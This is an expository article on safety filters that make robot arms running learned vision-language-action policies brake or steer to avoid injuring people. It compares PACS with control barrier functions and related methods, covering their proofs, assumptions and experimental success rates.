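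In tasks that require contact, such as taking an object from someone's hand, a movement is also acceptable if the robot's kinetic energy at any possible contact stays below an injury threshold. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses reachable sets to determine whether the robot could trap a body part against a table or between two of its own links. The threshold for a hand is 0.265 joules if the hand can move away and 0.014 joules if it could be trapped. For a robot part with an effective mass of 2 kg, these thresholds correspond to speeds of about 51 and 12 cm per second. The threshold for a fork near the eye is 0.001 joules, or about 3 cm per second with the same mass.

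### Why a verified stop is enough

The safety proof uses induction to show that the robot is safe at the start and that each step preserves safety. The robot starts out stationary, which counts as safe under the industrial standard that Thumm and Althoff follow, even if a person walks into it.

The robot leaves this state only if both the next step and the braking manoeuvre after it have passed the check. When the step ends, the robot can therefore begin a braking manoeuvre already known to be safe. The filter then checks another step with a new braking manoeuvre. If the check succeeds, the robot takes the step, and if it fails, the robot brakes using the old manoeuvre. In both cases it still has a safe way to stop, so the same argument applies to every later step.

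Each calculation covers only the fraction of a second until the next stop, but the guarantee has no time limit. Every check starts from new measurements, so over-approximation errors cannot build up over a long run as they do when a verifier computes hundreds of control steps in advance.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Sensors measure the positions of people and obstacles with a known maximum error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system.
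- No body part approaches the robot faster than a fixed limit, 1.6 metres per second in the later paper and 2 in the earlier one. A punch or a quick grab can be faster.
- The arm follows its planned trajectory within a known error, which has to cover disturbances and the imperfections of the motor controller.
- Where contact is allowed, people don't actively move into the robot in a way that hurts them, and engineers have a model of the surfaces that could trap someone.

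Accurate obstacle positions are hard to get without a tracking system. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, followed moving objects in simulated camera images with an error of about 5 cm. A reachability filter can allow for this error by enlarging each obstacle's region, but the enlargement must cover the largest possible error rather than a typical one. Larger regions also make the robot brake earlier.

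### Why the robot should stay on its path

Many filters steer around a hazard instead of braking. A common type uses a control barrier function, a number h that measures the distance from danger and must never become negative. The filter requires

ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the hazard, the more slowly it may approach. Among all the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's command.

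Suppose the policy commands 0.6 metres per second towards an obstacle and 0.2 sideways, and the condition limits the approach speed to 0.2. The closest permitted command keeps the sideways speed, so the angle between the robot's motion and the line towards the obstacle changes from 18° to 45°. A path-consistent filter would reduce both speeds to a third and keep the direction.

When the safety filter changes the robot's direction, it can take the robot to positions that never occurred in the demonstrations. The policy has learned what to do only near the demonstrated paths, so its next chunk of actions may be poor, and the robot may drift further away. Braking avoids most of this distribution shift because the robot still passes through the planned joint positions, only later.

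If a policy's inputs include the robot's speed, stopping halfway through a movement can also produce inputs unlike those in its training data. Römer and colleagues therefore gave their real-world policies no velocity readings. In simulation, the policy could infer speed from the last two positions it received, but braking still had little effect on success.

### Experiments with PACS

The simulated tests used three standard tasks: lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The group ran them in *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023), a simulator for robots that work near people, and added a sphere that moved across the tabletop. The table gives the success rate over 100 runs.

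| Method | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS trajectories with the safety check off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, one action at a time, no contact allowed | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, low-energy contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

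Braking itself had almost no effect on success, since PACS succeeded about as often with the check on as with it off. However, switching from the original controller to PACS trajectories reduced the average success rate from 91% to 70%. Römer and colleagues attribute this mainly to small errors in converting the policy's gripper movements into joint movements. A policy that outputs joint movements directly, as in the hardware tests, avoids the conversion.

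Planning through the whole chunk was also important. Earlier path-consistent filters can only plan to a single goal where the robot comes to rest, so the robot either stops at every waypoint or skips some.

The hardware tests used a Franka arm in three tasks. In the first, the robot sorted red blocks while a person took the green ones. In the second, it took blocks from a person's hand. In the third, it put a fork into a mouth, and the measured runs used a printed face with the mouth cut out. Each row of the next table covers 30 runs per setting. SmolVLA is a flow-matching policy with a transformer and a pretrained vision-language model.

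| Task | Policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in violation, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover | Diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | Diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The success rates with and without PACS differ by at most one run. There were no violations with PACS, while every run without it had at least one. A violation means that the computed regions overlapped while the robot had too much energy, not that the robot hit someone. PACS is built to prevent exactly this, so the absence of violations shows that the software worked as intended but is not independent evidence that the assumptions about people hold.

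In the sorting task, a control barrier function succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for PACS. Recorded paths show that the barrier function often pushed the gripper outside the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy then failed to recover. With nobody nearby, PACS and the standard controller both succeeded in 93% of runs, but PACS was faster, taking 21.7 seconds rather than 25.2.

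### When braking is not enough

The barrier function in these tests may have been an unusually weak baseline. Agarwal used a barrier filter to protect the gripper, wrist and forearm of a simulated arm controlled by the flow-matching policy π0.5. Most of the hazards moved. The filter cut the share of runs that disturbed the hazard from 66% to 27%, while task success hardly changed, from 63% to 61%. Steering around a hazard therefore doesn't always ruin the policy's performance. But Agarwal's filter offers no guarantee, because it carries out the policy's original command when no command satisfies all the conditions, while PACS brakes instead.

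The shift was severe when an obstacle was directly in the way. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a real arm on putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, with 20 runs per setting. Without a filter, every run of the policies trained on ordinary demonstrations ended in a collision. A barrier filter prevented all the collisions, but π0.5 then completed only 5% of runs on each task, down from 30% and 45%. A second policy, GR00T N1.5, completed 40% on each.

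Braking would not have helped, because a robot that must stay on a blocked path can only wait. Huang and colleagues instead varied the demonstrations. When they used the same number of demonstrations but included different routes to the goal, the success rate with the filter rose to between 65% and 75%, even though the added demonstrations contained no obstacles. It reached 75% to 90% when people demonstrated ways around an obstacle. The filter was still necessary, because without it π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in only 80% and 65% of runs with the two kinds of training. A policy trained this way might also work well with PACS, because the policy could choose a free route and the filter would only have to brake, but the paper doesn't test this combination.

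PACS cannot plan a new route, so Römer and colleagues designed it for moving obstacles. *RAIL*, an earlier reachability filter for diffusion policies by Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), handles static obstacles. It searches for a stopping manoeuvre that may leave the policy's path. It prevented all collisions in tests where the unfiltered policies collided in 5% to 35% of runs, but it reduced the best policies' performance. Some weaker policies completed the task safely more often because the filter led them to new routes. The safety proof needs a limit on each joint's acceleration. The group took this limit from the demonstrations and added a small margin, so a more abrupt movement could exceed it.

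*PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies the idea of keeping the path to cars as well as robot arms. It uses a barrier function, rather than reachable sets, to adjust mainly the car's speed along the path from a diffusion planner.

### Policy failures the filter cannot detect

A robot that never moves passes every check, so PACS cannot show that the policy will finish its task. The feeding policy failed in 37% of runs with or without the filter. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must stay out of a conference room when the room is in use and must eventually visit the break room. A filter can enforce the first requirement because a short stretch of movement can reveal a violation, but it can't enforce the second because the robot might still visit the break room later.

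The filter also doesn't show that the policy is robust to changed images. When a camera shift makes the policy send the arm to the wrong place, PACS can keep the arm from hitting anyone, but the task still fails. If the filter locates people with the same camera, the shift may also violate the filter's assumption about measurement error.

Other requirements cannot be written as regions that the robot must avoid. For example, picking up a green block instead of a red one in the sorting task is a mistake but not a collision. PACS also doesn't check whether the robot grips an object firmly enough or understands an instruction.

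The time the check takes doesn't depend on the size of the policy, because the check uses only the waypoints in the policy's chunk. It took 0.20 milliseconds on average, plus about 5 milliseconds to plan a trajectory for each new chunk. If a larger policy took longer to produce the next chunk, the robot could come to a verified stop and wait.
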